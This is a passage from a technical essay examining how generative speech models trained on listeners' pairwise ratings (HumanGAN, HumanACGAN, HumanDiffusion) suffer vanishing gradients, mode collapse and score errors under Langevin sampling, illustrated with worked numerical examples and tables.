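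Researchers who train language models have a similar problem when rewards only mark answers as right or wrong. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, perturb a model's parameters and count correct answers on a batch of questions. Two perturbed models may get the same number right, in which case comparing them gives no direction. Cho and Han derive a formula for how often this happens from the model's accuracy, the batch size and how strongly the two models' successes are correlated. Across 12 configurations, its predictions were off by 0.020 on average. The speech studies could have reported the corresponding figure, which is the share of pairs that listeners marked as equal at each distance from the real voices, but none did.

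### A noisy gradient and a vanished one

A noisy gradient is still right on average. Rating more pairs makes it less noisy, and even without more pairs, an algorithm can take many small steps so that the errors cancel out. *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons* (2025) shows this numerically with an algorithm that optimises its test functions using only noisy comparisons between two perturbed points.

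When every careful listener answers "equal", the estimated gradient is zero and the algorithm has nothing to accumulate. Berahas and colleagues' analysis covers this error too, because it assumes only that the error in each evaluation has an upper limit, not that it is random. They find that the estimates may be too inaccurate for the optimisation to make progress once the true gradient falls below a certain threshold. This threshold depends on the error limit, and using more perturbations doesn't remove it.

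Real listeners may fall anywhere between these cases. *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) describes a model with a response curve like the psychometric function. The number of comparisons needed depends on how flat the curve is around a tie. If listeners choose the better sample slightly more than half the time even when the difference is tiny, that number is large but finite. If they choose completely at random below some threshold, the curve is flat there, and small perturbations give no information about the gradient's direction.

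### Why the score is harder to estimate

HumanGAN needs only the gradient of $D$, but HumanDiffusion needs the score, which is the gradient of $\log D$. This equals the gradient of $D$ divided by $D$. In the worked example, the true score has length $|x|/9$, which is 0.33, 0.67 and 1 at distances of 3, 6 and 9. The score grows with distance while the gradient of $D$ shrinks, because a small absolute change in acceptability can be a large relative change.

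Dividing by $D$ amplifies the noise in the same way. At distance 3, dividing 0.112 by 0.607 gives an error of 0.18 per component. At distance 6 the error is 0.83, which is more than the true score. At distance 9, where $D$ is 0.011, the error is about 10, while the true score is 1. HumanDiffusion used 20 pairs per point, which would halve these errors, but an error of 5 at distance 9 is still far too large.

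Dividing by a known number doesn't change the ratio of signal to noise, so the estimate at distance 9 is no more likely to point the wrong way than before, but it now has a large effect. A sample far from the real data with a random gradient gets a small random push in HumanGAN, whereas in HumanDiffusion the same answers would produce a random push many times stronger than the correct one. The least reliable points would have the largest scores.

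The algorithm also has to estimate $D$. If its estimate at distance 9 is too low by 0.01, the score is ten times too large, and if it is too high by 0.01, the score is about half what it should be. Listeners can't rate that precisely with a slider. If the estimate were exactly zero, the score would be undefined. HumanDiffusion (Ueda et al.) avoids this by training a network to predict $D$ with a sigmoid output, which is always greater than zero.

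The network also predicts the gradient, and fitting it to 300 points smooths out some of the noise. The amount of smoothing depends on whether the algorithm divides by $D$ before or after the fit, and the paper is unclear about this. The text describes one of the network's outputs as the gradient of $D$, but the training formula compares that output with the gradient of $\log D$. If the network first learns $D$ and its gradient, it averages out some of the error before the division. If it learns directly from estimated scores, which have already been divided by $D$, the errors at distance 9 are 55 times as large as those at distance 3. Training on squared error would then give the errors at distance 9 about 3,000 times the weight.

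### What the measured gradients look like

Two of the studies plotted their estimates. In HumanACGAN, Ueda and colleagues drew the gradient at each of 50 samples as an arrow on maps of acceptability made from separate ratings. The arrows pointed towards the better-rated areas, both for naturalness and for how well a sound matched the intended vowel. This is a useful check because the gradients were estimated without the ratings used for the maps. But the study measured no angles, so the agreement can only be judged by eye, and the generator's starting parameters had been chosen so that its first samples already covered well-rated areas. The plot therefore supports the estimator only where listeners can judge the samples.

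Ueda and colleagues went much further out in HumanDiffusion, scattering its 300 starting points around the real voices with a standard deviation of 10 in each direction. The estimated gradients extend well beyond the range of the real voices, which fits the earlier finding that people accept more than the data contains. The gradients are almost zero past about ±5 on the horizontal axis, which Ueda and colleagues attribute to extremely poor sound quality.

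The choice of starting points made the experiment inefficient. If real voices follow the standard Gaussian that the study assumes, only about 12 per cent of the starting points fall within five units of the origin, and half are more than 11.8 units away. Only about 35 starting points were therefore in the region where listeners gave directional information, and roughly 5,300 of the 6,000 pairs were outside it, where they gave almost none.

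The near-zero arrows in the plot suggest that listeners mostly gave the two sounds the same mark, as expected from the scale floor, rather than moving the sliders arbitrarily. If they had moved the sliders arbitrarily, with an error of 0.5 in each difference, averaging 20 pairs would have left random arrows with a typical length of 0.08, almost half as long as the longest gradient in the worked example. This is only an inference from a figure without numbers, and smaller random errors would be hard to see in it.

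Preliminary trials also suggest this. Ueda and colleagues report that, without a correction pulling the gradient toward real data, the scores of extremely poor samples were very close to zero and the sampling did not converge. Amplified noise would have made those scores large. The gradients seem to have been so small that even dividing them by a tiny $D$ left the scores near zero.

This makes forced choices a riskier remedy in HumanDiffusion than in HumanGAN, because division by $D$ would amplify any random preferences.

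### How far apart should the two versions be?

If the two versions are too similar, listeners hear no difference and the estimated gradient vanishes. If they are too different, the estimate describes a wide surrounding area rather than the slope at the sample. Fujii and colleagues report both problems and chose $\sigma$ after trying several values in preliminary experiments. Tang and colleagues, whose method uses human rankings of images, recommend making the perturbation as small as possible while people can still tell the results apart.

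For pairs of equal and opposite perturbations, Berahas and colleagues put the trade-off into a formula. The difference between the smoothed gradient and the true one is at most

$$nM\sigma^2+\frac{\sqrt n\,\epsilon}{\sigma},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions, $\epsilon$ is the largest possible error in one evaluation, and $M$ limits how quickly the curvature of the function changes. The first term is the effect of the blur, which grows with $\sigma$, and the second is the effect of the errors, which shrinks. The sum is smallest at $\sigma=\sqrt[3]{\epsilon/(2\sqrt n\,M)}$. An experimenter would therefore need to know both how inaccurate the listeners are and how acceptability curves, and both probably vary across the plane.

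In the worked example, the best choice depends strongly on distance. The next table uses the same $D$, answer error of 0.5 and target signal of twice the noise.

| Spread σ | Expected gradient at distance 3 (true value 0.202) | Pairs needed | Expected gradient at distance 9 (true value 0.011) | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.194 | 27 | 0.012 | 7,090 |
| 1 | 0.172 | 8 | 0.014 | 1,260 |
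| 2 | 0.113 | 5 | 0.021 | 138 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 7 | 0.026 | 40 |

Tripling $\sigma$ from 1 to 3 reduces the number of pairs needed at distance 9 from 1,260 to 40. With larger perturbations, one of the two versions often lands much closer to the centre, where acceptability is high enough for listeners to notice it. At distance 3, the larger $\sigma$ helps little and shrinks the estimate to a third of the true gradient.

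The example favours large perturbations because its $D$ is the same in every direction, so the blurred gradient always points to the centre. Real acceptability may have a sharp edge on one side, or two separate regions of good voices with a gap between them. A wide blur could merge the two regions and steer samples into the gap. Still, it seems worth testing a large $\sigma$ far from the real voices and a smaller one near them, which none of the three studies tried. HumanACGAN used a $\sigma$ of 2 everywhere, and the other two used 1.

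Work on other problems offers limited guidance. Salimans and colleagues saw no benefit from adapting $\sigma$ during training, but their programs played video games and controlled simulated robots, and a computer calculated the result of every trial. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) derives the best perturbation size for fine-tuning language models from the noise and the curvature, but leaves open how to measure them during a run and whether the measurements would be too noisy to use.

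### How many comparisons does training take?

HumanGAN needed 2,000 pairs. HumanACGAN used half as many samples, so it needed 50 × 5 × 4 = 1,000 pairs, but listeners answered two questions about each pair, one on naturalness and one on the vowel, for 2,000 answers in total. HumanDiffusion's 6,000 pairs required 12,000 ratings, one for each sound. Unlike the other two, it collected all its ratings once, before sampling began. HumanGAN needs new ratings after every update because the update changes the samples.

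All these numbers are small compared with what accurate gradients far from real data would require. HumanDiffusion would have needed 1,260 pairs at each of its 300 starting points, or 378,000 pairs in total. At ten seconds per pair, that is more than 1,000 hours of listening.

Rankings can provide more information per session. A full ranking of six images contains 15 pairwise comparisons, by Tang and colleagues' formula. These provide less information than 15 independent comparisons because each image appears in several, but they still reduce the variance of the gradient estimate. Rankings don't solve the problem of very poor samples, because a person who can't tell which of two is better is unlikely to be able to rank six.

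The number of dimensions, $n$, affects the number of perturbations needed even more. Under Berahas and colleagues' formula, it has to grow in proportion to $n+1$ to keep the same relative error. HumanGAN's five pairs per sample in two dimensions would become about 857 for the full spectral envelope of 513 numbers. With 100 samples and four iterations, the total would be about 343,000 pairs, even with perfect listeners. In Berahas and colleagues' simulations with 32 dimensions, 128 perturbations kept the error below half the gradient's length only about half the time.

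Imperfect listeners make this worse. A random perturbation in many dimensions mostly goes in directions that don't affect acceptability. If its total length stays the same, the part that lies along the gradient is about 16 times smaller in 513 dimensions than in two, and so is the difference in acceptability between the two versions. The number of pairs needed to keep the total error from inconsistent answers constant therefore grows with the square of the dimension. Making every component larger would help listeners but increase the blur. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of functions, the estimate converges to the true gradient when $\sigma$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, but perturbations that small would make the differences even harder for listeners to judge.

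Recent work on language models seems to contradict these estimates. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) fine-tunes models with billions of parameters by perturbing every parameter, and *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* finds that the improvement per update levels off at about 30 perturbed copies. The gradient estimates in these experiments are still very inaccurate. A model moves about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in useful ones, apparently with little harm to its performance.

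Salimans and colleagues had already argued that the intrinsic difficulty of the problem matters more than the number of parameters. For example, listing every input of a model twice doubles its parameters without making the problem harder. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that comparison-based methods can also be more efficient when only a few components of the gradient matter.

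The same could be true of voices. Many changes to a spectral envelope are inaudible, and a generator could drift in those ways without sounding less natural. But a computer scores the language models, and can detect differences that a listener would miss. For listeners' ratings to give a useful gradient for voices, each perturbation has to change something audible, and the listeners' answers have to favour the better version.

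The speech studies kept the problem manageable by using only two principal components, which are not necessarily the directions that matter most for naturalness. Nobody has measured how the required number of comparisons grows as more components are used to describe the voice, and Ueda and colleagues leave higher dimensions to future work.

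## How does this bias the distribution that is learned?

HumanGAN and HumanACGAN update the generator along the perceptual gradient, so that its samples should become more acceptable to raters. HumanDiffusion samples by Langevin dynamics, which also follows the gradient but adds random noise at every step. Where the ratings provide no gradient, samples in HumanGAN and HumanACGAN stay where they are, while those in HumanDiffusion move at random. In both cases, the samples don't end up with the human-acceptable distribution.

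### Samples that stay where they started

In the worked example, acceptability falls off equally in every direction from the average voice, as $\exp(-|x|^2/18)$. Suppose that listeners make no errors and that the algorithm can move each sample separately by the full expected gradient at every step. A sample that starts three units from the average voice then gets within one unit of it in about 15 steps. Starting from six units away takes about 37 steps, from nine about 126, and from twelve about 1,270.

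If a generator starts with half its samples three units from the centre and half nine units away, then after 20 steps the inner half is at 0.6 units and the outer half is at 8.7. In the human-acceptable distribution for this example, 92 per cent of samples lie between one and eight units out, where the generator now produces nothing. If all the samples had started at three units, they would all be near the centre, and if they had all started at nine, they would still form a ring of very bad voices. The result depends on where training began, even though the listeners and their standards are the same in each case.

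A real generator can't move its samples separately, because they all depend on the same parameters. Let $g_n$ be the estimated gradient at sample $n$, and let $J_n$ be the matrix of derivatives of that sample with respect to the parameters. An update with learning rate $\alpha$ then moves sample $m$ by approximately

$$\alpha\, J_m \sum_{n} J_n^{\top} g_n .$$

A sample with no gradient of its own can therefore still move, because other samples have gradients, but any improvement is luck. If most of the usable gradients come from voices to the left of the peak, the update shifts samples to the right. A bad voice on the far right may then get even worse, and its own ratings provide no gradient to correct this. If every sample is in the flat region, the gradients sum to zero and the generator keeps the distribution that its random starting parameters gave it.

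### Mode collapse needs no bad raters

The inner samples in the example bunched up at the centre for a different reason. Averaged over all possible samples, HumanGAN's objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[D(x)] = \int p_g(x)\,D(x)\,dx .$$

The average of $D$ over the samples is highest when they are all at the peak of $D$, so mode collapse maximizes the objective even with perfect raters. Better ratings help move samples out of the region where $D$ is flat, but they also speed up the collapse.

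An ordinary GAN discourages the generator from producing too many samples in one place. If too many samples fall there, $p_g$ rises and the best discriminator's output, $p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}}+p_g)$, falls, so moving some samples elsewhere improves the generator's score. HumanGAN's listeners judge one pair at a time and don't know what the other samples sound like, so they would rate every copy of an excellent voice as excellent, even if the generator produced a hundred.

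Ueda and colleagues describe HumanGAN's problem as similar to the mode collapse that GANs suffer in practice. But a collapsed GAN has not reached the optimum of its objective, which is the whole data distribution, whereas a collapsed HumanGAN satisfies its objective.

Fujii and colleagues, who saw both problems in their experiments, write that collapse occurs when the first samples are near the peak of acceptability, and that gradients vanish when the samples are far from anything people accept. The objective suggests that starting near the peak only makes the collapse happen sooner, because with enough training any sample with a usable gradient should end up at a peak. Ueda and colleagues accordingly write that HumanGAN's training has to stop before it converges, so its result depends on when training ends as well as where it begins.

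The upper limit of a rating scale might preserve some variety. If listeners give the top mark to a range of voices, acceptability is flat there too, so training on the ratings moves samples within that range very little, but nothing spreads them across it either.

The objective lacks a reward for variety. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when two distributions are identical, makes this explicit:

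$$\text{KL}(p_g\,\|\,p_{\text{human}}) = \log Z - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[\log D(x)] - H(p_g).$$

Here $H(p_g)$ is the entropy of the generator's distribution, and it is larger when the samples are more spread out. To match the human-acceptable distribution, a generator has to balance acceptability against entropy, but HumanGAN maximises only acceptability.

### What can four iterations show?

Fujii and colleagues stopped training after four iterations. Their plots show the 100 samples moving from poorly rated to better-rated parts of the vowel plane. Listeners then rated samples generated from the random inputs used in training and from new inputs, and acceptability had risen for both.

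Ueda and colleagues also stopped HumanACGAN's training after four iterations. Its generator maximised naturalness plus $\lambda$ times class acceptability (how well a sound matches its intended vowel), with $\lambda$ set to 2. In the final test, 160 listeners rated the trained generator's samples higher on both, again for new inputs as well as old ones. Including class acceptability keeps the two vowels apart but doesn't spread the samples within a vowel, so the best solution is still one ideal /i/ and one ideal /e/.

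These results show that listeners' answers can improve a generator, at least where listeners can judge its samples. The test with new inputs adds only a little evidence, because each input is two random numbers from a fixed range, and a network with a few dozen parameters gives similar outputs for similar inputs. The network could hardly have improved the 100 training samples without also improving the samples in between.

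Both papers conclude that the generator can represent the human-acceptable distribution, but higher acceptability is weak evidence for that. In the worked example, samples from the exact human-acceptable distribution have an average acceptability of 0.5, because that distribution includes many mediocre voices. Samples that follow the real voices average 0.9, and a fully collapsed generator scores 1. The half-and-half generator described above raises its average from 0.31 to 0.50 in 20 steps, which matches the correct distribution even though half its samples are almost identical and the other half are terrible.

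The choice of starting point makes the plots hard to interpret too. Fujii and colleagues say that training never used the map of acceptability, but they used it to help choose the starting parameters. For HumanACGAN, Ueda and colleagues also required each vowel's samples to overlap the other vowel's region at the start, so that training would have something to separate. Some of the trained generators' coverage may therefore come from how the starting point was chosen. Four iterations are also probably too few for a collapse to show.

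### A run of 10,000 iterations

In the HumanDiffusion paper, Ueda and colleagues retrained HumanGAN for 10,000 iterations, again starting from parameters that covered the neighbourhood of the acceptable voices. By the end, the samples had collapsed. They conclude that HumanGAN needs a limit on the number of iterations, set by trial and error.

The gradients in this run came from a network that Ueda and colleagues had trained on HumanDiffusion's ratings, not directly from listeners. With 100 samples and five pairs per sample, 10,000 iterations would have required five million comparisons, or almost 14,000 hours of listening at ten seconds per pair. The network had apparently already learned the added pull toward real data, so its gradients pointed to the centre even where the listeners' answers had given almost no gradient.

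The run is a good test of the objective because the flat region was gone and the gradients no longer varied from one listener to the next. The generator still collapsed. But the run can't show how HumanGAN would behave with live raters over the same number of iterations. Samples in the flat region might have stayed there, and new errors at every iteration would have kept the collapsed samples moving around the peak. The pull may also have contributed to the collapse, because it draws samples to the middle of the real voices regardless of how listeners rate them.

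The run also used a different generator and training algorithm from the 2019 experiment. The new generator had three hidden layers of 128 units, giving it about 34,000 parameters instead of 42. The run used Adam, which rescales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, so even small gradients can produce sizeable updates. Because of these differences, 10,000 iterations here are not equivalent to 2,500 times the original training, although the optimum of the objective is the same.

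### How does Langevin dynamics keep samples apart?

Langevin dynamics supplies the variety that HumanGAN's objective lacks. It starts with a set of points and moves each one many times by the rule

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,s(x_t) + \epsilon\, r_t ,$$

where $s(x_t)$ is the score, $\epsilon$ sets the step size, and $r_t$ is fresh random noise from a standard normal distribution. The score moves the point towards more acceptable samples, and the noise pushes it in a random direction.

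These two effects balance at exactly the right distribution. If the points currently have density $p$, the score carries probability along at a rate proportional to $p\,s$, while the noise spreads it from crowded to empty areas at a rate proportional to $-\nabla p$. For small steps, the net flow is

$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,(p\,s - \nabla p).$$

It is zero when $s = \nabla p/p = \nabla \log p$. If $s$ is the gradient of $\log D$, the points therefore settle into a distribution $p$ proportional to $D$, which is the human-acceptable distribution. The algorithm doesn't need the constant $Z$, because a constant factor has no effect on the gradient of a logarithm. With correct scores and enough time, the starting points don't affect the final distribution.

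Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, point out that the result is exact only in the limit of infinitely many, infinitely small steps. They multiply the noise by $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, whereas the HumanDiffusion paper's formula multiplies it by $\epsilon$. The HumanDiffusion paper reports a step size of 0.0001 and 100,000 steps. Under its own formula, the noise would move a sample by only about 0.03 units in each direction over the whole run, too little to explore the vowel plane. Under Song and Ermon's, it would be about 3.2 units, so the reported step size probably follows their notation.

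### A score of zero is not an acceptability of zero

If listeners can't tell two bad samples apart and the estimated score is zero, the rule reduces to a random walk, $x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon r_t$. After $t$ steps, its typical displacement in each coordinate is $\epsilon\sqrt{t}$, which grows without limit, so the sample never settles.

When listeners give every distant sound the lowest rating, they mean that all these sounds are equally bad, so the sampler should rarely or never produce them. But the score measures only relative changes in acceptability. Where the ratings are constant, the score is zero, and Langevin dynamics treats the whole outer region as no worse than its inner edge.

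Suppose the scores in the worked example are correct within five units of the centre and zero outside. Acceptability at the edge is a quarter of its peak value, and the sampler behaves as if acceptability stayed at that level everywhere beyond it. If a wall kept all samples within 8.9 units of the centre, half of them would eventually lie beyond five units. With the wall at 20 units, 87 per cent would. Without a wall there is no final distribution, because a constant density over an infinite plane has infinite total probability, and the share of samples near the centre slowly falls towards zero.

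A random walk on a plane eventually returns to the middle, but the average wait is infinite. In three or more dimensions, some samples never return, so describing voices with more components would make the problem worse. This account fits the preliminary trials of HumanDiffusion, in which scores far from the middle were close to zero and sampling did not converge.

The result also depends on where sampling starts. A sample that starts far from the acceptable voices can reach them only by chance, while one that starts among them may take a long time to leave. So a short run from a good start can look correct even though a longer run would not.

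Wrong scores would cause a different problem from zero scores. HumanGAN's errors change between iterations because its ratings do, but HumanDiffusion's network stays the same throughout sampling, so a score that points the wrong way in the outer area would misdirect every sample that passes. Several such scores could point towards each other, and samples would then gather at a place that no listener preferred.

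### Ordinary models also have poor scores far from their data

Song and Ermon described much the same weakness in models that learn from recordings or pictures alone. Such a model estimates the score of $p_{\text{data}}$ by score matching, which trains a network $s$ to minimise the average squared error

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\|s(x) - \nabla\log p_{\text{data}}(x)\|^2\big].$$

The training loss is averaged over the data, so regions with almost no data contribute almost nothing to it, and the network could output anything there without a noticeable penalty. Song and Ermon demonstrated this with two round clusters of data in a plane, one centred at (−5, −5) with a fifth of the data and one at (5, 5) with the rest. The estimated scores were reliable only close to the cluster centres.

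An ordinary model has this problem because it has no examples in the empty areas, and more data would help wherever the data distribution isn't practically zero. HumanDiffusion, by contrast, had plenty of ratings far from the real voices, but they contained little information about direction, so more ratings of the same kind would not add much.

Song and Ermon got the wrong proportions when they sampled the two clusters with Langevin dynamics, even though they used exact scores. Inside one cluster, the score barely depends on how much data the other cluster has, because multiplying a density by a constant doesn't change the gradient of its logarithm. Samples can correct the proportions only by crossing the gap between the clusters, which they rarely do. So if people accept two separate groups of voices with unnatural sounds in between, the share of samples in each group will depend for a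 very long time on where the samples started, even with perfect raters.

In *Simulation-based Inference via Langevin Dynamics with Score Matching*, Jiang, Wang and Yang (2026) estimate the unknown parameters of a simulator whose probabilities cannot be calculated directly. They found that drawing training examples from the whole range of possible parameters leaves the score inaccurate near the true values, where the sampler needs it. They therefore first find roughly where the true values lie and run most simulations there. HumanDiffusion instead scattered its starting points widely. But concentrating the ratings improves the score only within the area they cover, and the sampler still needs something to keep it from leaving that area.

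### Is a small average error enough?

Score errors in the outer area can matter even though the correct distribution has very little probability there. *On the Robustness of Langevin Dynamics to Score Function Error* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that Langevin dynamics can produce almost entirely the wrong samples even when the average error of the score estimate is arbitrarily small. This error is averaged over the target distribution and is the same quantity that score matching minimises.

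In the simplest construction, the estimated score traps samples near where they start. The target is a round Gaussian in $d$ dimensions centred $7\sqrt d$ from the origin, and sampling starts from a standard Gaussian centred at the origin. The estimated score is exactly right beyond $5\sqrt d$ from the origin, points strongly back to the origin within $4\sqrt d$, and changes smoothly between the two in the region separating them.

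In high dimensions, almost all of a Gaussian's probability lies about $\sqrt d$ from its centre. The target therefore has practically no probability in the trap, so the error averaged over the target is exponentially small in $d$. But every sample starts inside the trap and takes exponentially long to escape. In a simulation with 50 dimensions and the target about 42 units away, the measured error was zero to the reported precision, but after 1,000 steps the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target was still about 22,800, compared with 6.2 when the simulation used the true score.

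In a second construction, which Cao and colleagues consider their main result, sampling starts at real examples from the target. The estimated score is correct almost everywhere but has a small trap around each training example, a simple form of memorisation. If sampling starts at the training examples, it stays near them for an exponentially long time and produces only near-copies. In their simulations, which used a network deliberately trained on repeated examples, starting from fresh examples mostly gave better results than starting from the training examples. The difference was large for a single Gaussian and smaller for a mixture of two.

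A third theorem allows any starting point and sets no minimum number of dimensions, but it applies only in the limit of infinite time. Cao and colleagues choose a narrow cone that contains very little of the target's probability, and use a score that points outward along it. Each time a sample enters the cone, it has some chance of never leaving, so in the long run nearly all samples are there. As printed, the construction changes the score only in a small ball inside the cone, but the proof seems to need the outward score throughout the cone, because a sample that left the ball would otherwise follow the correct score again. The slip looks repairable, since the calculation of the average error already covers the whole cone.

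Earlier results guarantee good samples only under extra conditions. *Convergence for score-based generative modeling with polynomial complexity* requires the sampler to start close to the target and run for a moderate time.

According to this 2022 paper, the sampler can eventually settle into a distribution arbitrarily far from the target even if the average error is small. Koehler and Vuong (2023), in *Sampling Multimodal Distributions with the Vanilla Score*, prove that Langevin dynamics works for a broad class of distributions with several clusters if it starts at real samples from the target and stops early. They suggest that stopping early helps because it gives samples less chance to enter areas where the score is poor.

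### Do the theorems fit human ratings?

The theorems apply when the average error is small, but it may not be small with human raters. The next table extends the worked example by setting the score to zero beyond various distances. It compares the resulting average squared error with that of a useless estimate that is zero everywhere. The last column shows how far out a wall would have to be for half of the samples to end up where the score was set to zero.

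| Score is zero beyond | Share of the target out there | Average squared error, relative to the useless estimate | Distance of the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 60% | 8.9 |
| 9 | 1.1% | 6% | 41 |
| 12 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 232 |

HumanDiffusion's measured gradients almost vanished beyond about five units on the horizontal axis. If real acceptability resembles the example, the error is large even on average, which is reason enough to expect bad samples. If listeners could still judge voices at twelve units, the average error would be tiny. Without a wall, the samples would still never settle, but they would leave so slowly that a run of ordinary length might not show it.

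The first two constructions also need many dimensions, because a large trap can contain so little of the target's probability only in a high-dimensional space. They don't apply to the vowel plane but might apply to the full spectral envelope of 513 numbers, since the simulations showed the effect with 50 dimensions.

In all three constructions the errors are placed deliberately, and Cao and colleagues leave open whether such errors arise when a network learns a score in practice. Human ratings aren't designed to produce a trap or an outward-pointing cone, but they do produce errors that count little in an average over the target, because listeners fail where acceptability is low. The flat area also surrounds the acceptable voices, so samples can reach it without finding a narrow way out.

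The third theorem also assumes that the target has some probability everywhere and that its score points back strongly enough at great distances. The worked example meets both conditions, but real acceptability may not. If every listener rates a sound zero, $\log D$ is undefined there, so there is no true score to compare the estimate with.

Diffusion models, the usual type of image generator today, avoid much of this problem. They learn scores for many versions of the data, from very noisy to almost clean, and use them in that order. Cao and colleagues cite proofs that the sampling error of diffusion models grows only in proportion to the average score error across these versions. HumanDiffusion, despite its name, uses a single score without noise levels.

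Listeners could in principle supply the missing noise levels. Blurring the human-acceptable distribution with Gaussian noise of spread $\sigma$ gives a distribution proportional to the smoothed acceptability $D_\sigma$. Ratings of perturbation pairs with spread $\sigma$ estimate the gradient of $D_\sigma$, and the average rating of the perturbed versions estimates $D_\sigma$. A sampler could therefore use ratings of widely spaced pairs first and closely spaced pairs later. The widely spaced pairs would give clearer directions far out, and the closely spaced pairs would remove the blur that makes the wider ones inaccurate near the centre.

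## Does keeping samples near real examples solve the problem?

Keeping samples close to real examples helps because listeners can compare voices that resemble real ones. HumanGAN and HumanACGAN did this only at the start, by choosing a generator whose first samples sounded acceptable. HumanDiffusion collected its ratings around real voices and added a pull toward real data to the estimated gradient. These measures got training to work on the vowel plane. But choosing the generator required a map of acceptability, which makes training unnecessary, and where ratings are missing, the pull relies on the assumption that moving toward real data improves a sample.

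### Choosing the start from the answer

Fujii and colleagues write in their list of HumanGAN's limitations that they initialised it using real data, but in the experiment they used the acceptability map to help choose the starting parameters. Ueda and colleagues also used an acceptability map to help choose HumanACGAN's starting parameters, explaining that vanishing gradients and mode collapse remain in their method too.

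Anyone with such a map can sample from the human-acceptable distribution without training a generator. They can pick a grid cell with probability proportional to its average rating, then pick a random point inside the cell. The samples match the distribution as closely as the grid allows. This method needs no perturbation pairs and can't collapse.

A map is also practical only in very few dimensions. With 20 cells along each axis and five ratings per cell, two dimensions require 2,000 ratings, about as many as HumanGAN used in its whole training. Three dimensions require 40,000, and ten require about 50 trillion.

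An engineer could start more easily from real data, by training an ordinary GAN on recordings and then continuing with listeners' ratings. This requires no map. In the worked example, 99 per cent of real voices lie within three units of the average voice, where five pairs per sample usually give the right direction, so the gradient would not vanish at the outset. But HumanGAN would then move these samples towards the peak of acceptability. The generator would end up with a narrower range than the recordings and would not reach the unrecorded voices that were the reason for using ratings. In the later rerun of HumanGAN, collapse was already visible after 1,000 iterations despite a favourable start.

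HumanDiffusion also starts its sampler at real voices, and the noise in Langevin dynamics carries the samples outwards. Koehler and Vuong's theorem supports starting at real examples, but it assumes that those examples come from the sampler's target distribution. HumanDiffusion's target is wider than the real-data distribution it starts from, so its samples have to cross the area in between, and the scores have to be accurate there.

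### How HumanDiffusion collects its ratings

Ueda and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They take 100 real voices as points on the vowel plane.
2. Around each voice, they draw three starting points from a normal distribution with a spread of 10 in each direction.
3. For each starting point, they make 20 perturbation pairs with a spread of 1. The 150 listeners mark both sounds of a pair with sliders from 0 (unnatural) to 1 (natural), which comes to about 80 marks per listener.
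4. The differences between the marks give the gradient. The average of the two marks in each pair gives one estimate of $D$, so each starting point has 20 estimates. The algorithm smooths these into a curve and takes its peak, the mode.
5. The algorithm adds the pull toward real data to the gradient.
6. A neural network trains on the 300 starting points to predict $D$ and the two components of the gradient.
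7. The sampler draws 200 points from the standard Gaussian that stands for real voices, and moves them for 100,000 steps of Langevin dynamics with the network's scores.

This approach needs no map of acceptability, and the listeners finish their work before sampling begins. But it depends heavily on the network, which has about 33,800 adjustable parameters and trains on only 900 numbers, so it could reproduce much of the noise in the listeners' responses. Ueda and colleagues did not set aside any starting points to check the network's predictions.

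The starting points are also not very near the real voices. Their spread of 10 is ten times that of the voices, so only about 35 of the 300 points fell within five units of the centre. A spread of 3 would have put about 214 there with the same number of ratings. But the network would then have had to extrapolate the scores further out, so a narrower spread would be safe only if something kept the sampler inside the rated area.

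"Near" is harder to define in more dimensions. Song and Ermon discuss the manifold hypothesis, the idea that real data such as images lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. If the same is true of voices, a random shift of a full spectral envelope will almost always leave that surface. Many of these shifts may be inaudible, but larger ones could turn a good voice into noise while keeping it numerically close to a recording. This problem hardly arises on the vowel plane, because real voices vary along both of its axes.

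Choosing the mode also means that dividing the gradient by it may give a field that is not the score of any distribution. Dividing by the average mark instead would give the score of a blurred version of the human-acceptable distribution.

### The pull and where it comes from

For a starting point $\hat x$ drawn around the real voice $x_n$, HumanDiffusion changes the estimated gradient to

$$\nabla D(\hat x) + b\,(\hat x - x_n).$$

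The difference $\hat x - x_n$ points away from the real voice, so $b$ must be negative for the extra term to point back toward it, although the paper doesn't give the sign of $b$. Ueda and colleagues justify the term by assuming that real data do not sound poor. In their preliminary trials, sampling did not converge without the term.

Each starting point is pulled towards its own real voice, but the sampler is pulled towards the centre of all the voices. The starting points are scattered so widely that a point's position gives almost no information about which voice it came from, and a network trained on squared error learns the average pull at each position. For a point $x$, the average source lies only $1/101$ of the way from the centre to $x$, so the learned pull is 99 per cent as strong as a pull straight to the centre. The trained network's plotted field does point towards the centre.

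Ordinary diffusion models learn from nearly the same term. In denoising score matching, which Song and Ermon use, the algorithm adds normal noise of spread $\sigma$ to a real example $x_n$ and trains a network to output

$$-\frac{\hat x - x_n}{\sigma^2}.$$

The best possible network then outputs the score of the real-data distribution blurred by that noise. With a spread of 10, this target is exactly the pull with $b=-0.01$. So where listeners provide no direction, HumanDiffusion relies on a very blurred model of the recordings.

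HumanDiffusion adds the pull toward real data to the gradient of $D$ and then divides by $D$, so the pull becomes very strong wherever acceptability is low. If the pull were added to the score instead, the sampler's target would be the product of the human-acceptable distribution and the blurred real-data distribution. That target is easy to interpret, and in the worked example it would reduce the variance in each direction only from 9 to 8.3.

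The gentler version would probably not have been enough. Suppose again that listeners give no direction beyond five units. With $b=-0.01$ added to the score, sampling would converge, but more than three quarters of the samples would end up beyond five units, compared with a quarter in the correct distribution.

### What the pull costs

The next table uses the acceptability function from the worked example, with $b=-0.01$, and assumes listeners make no errors. The last two columns give the share of samples beyond each distance.

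| Distance from centre | True gradient | Pull | Pull relative to true gradient | Correct share further out | Share further out with the pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.202 | 0.03 | 15% | 61% | 53% |
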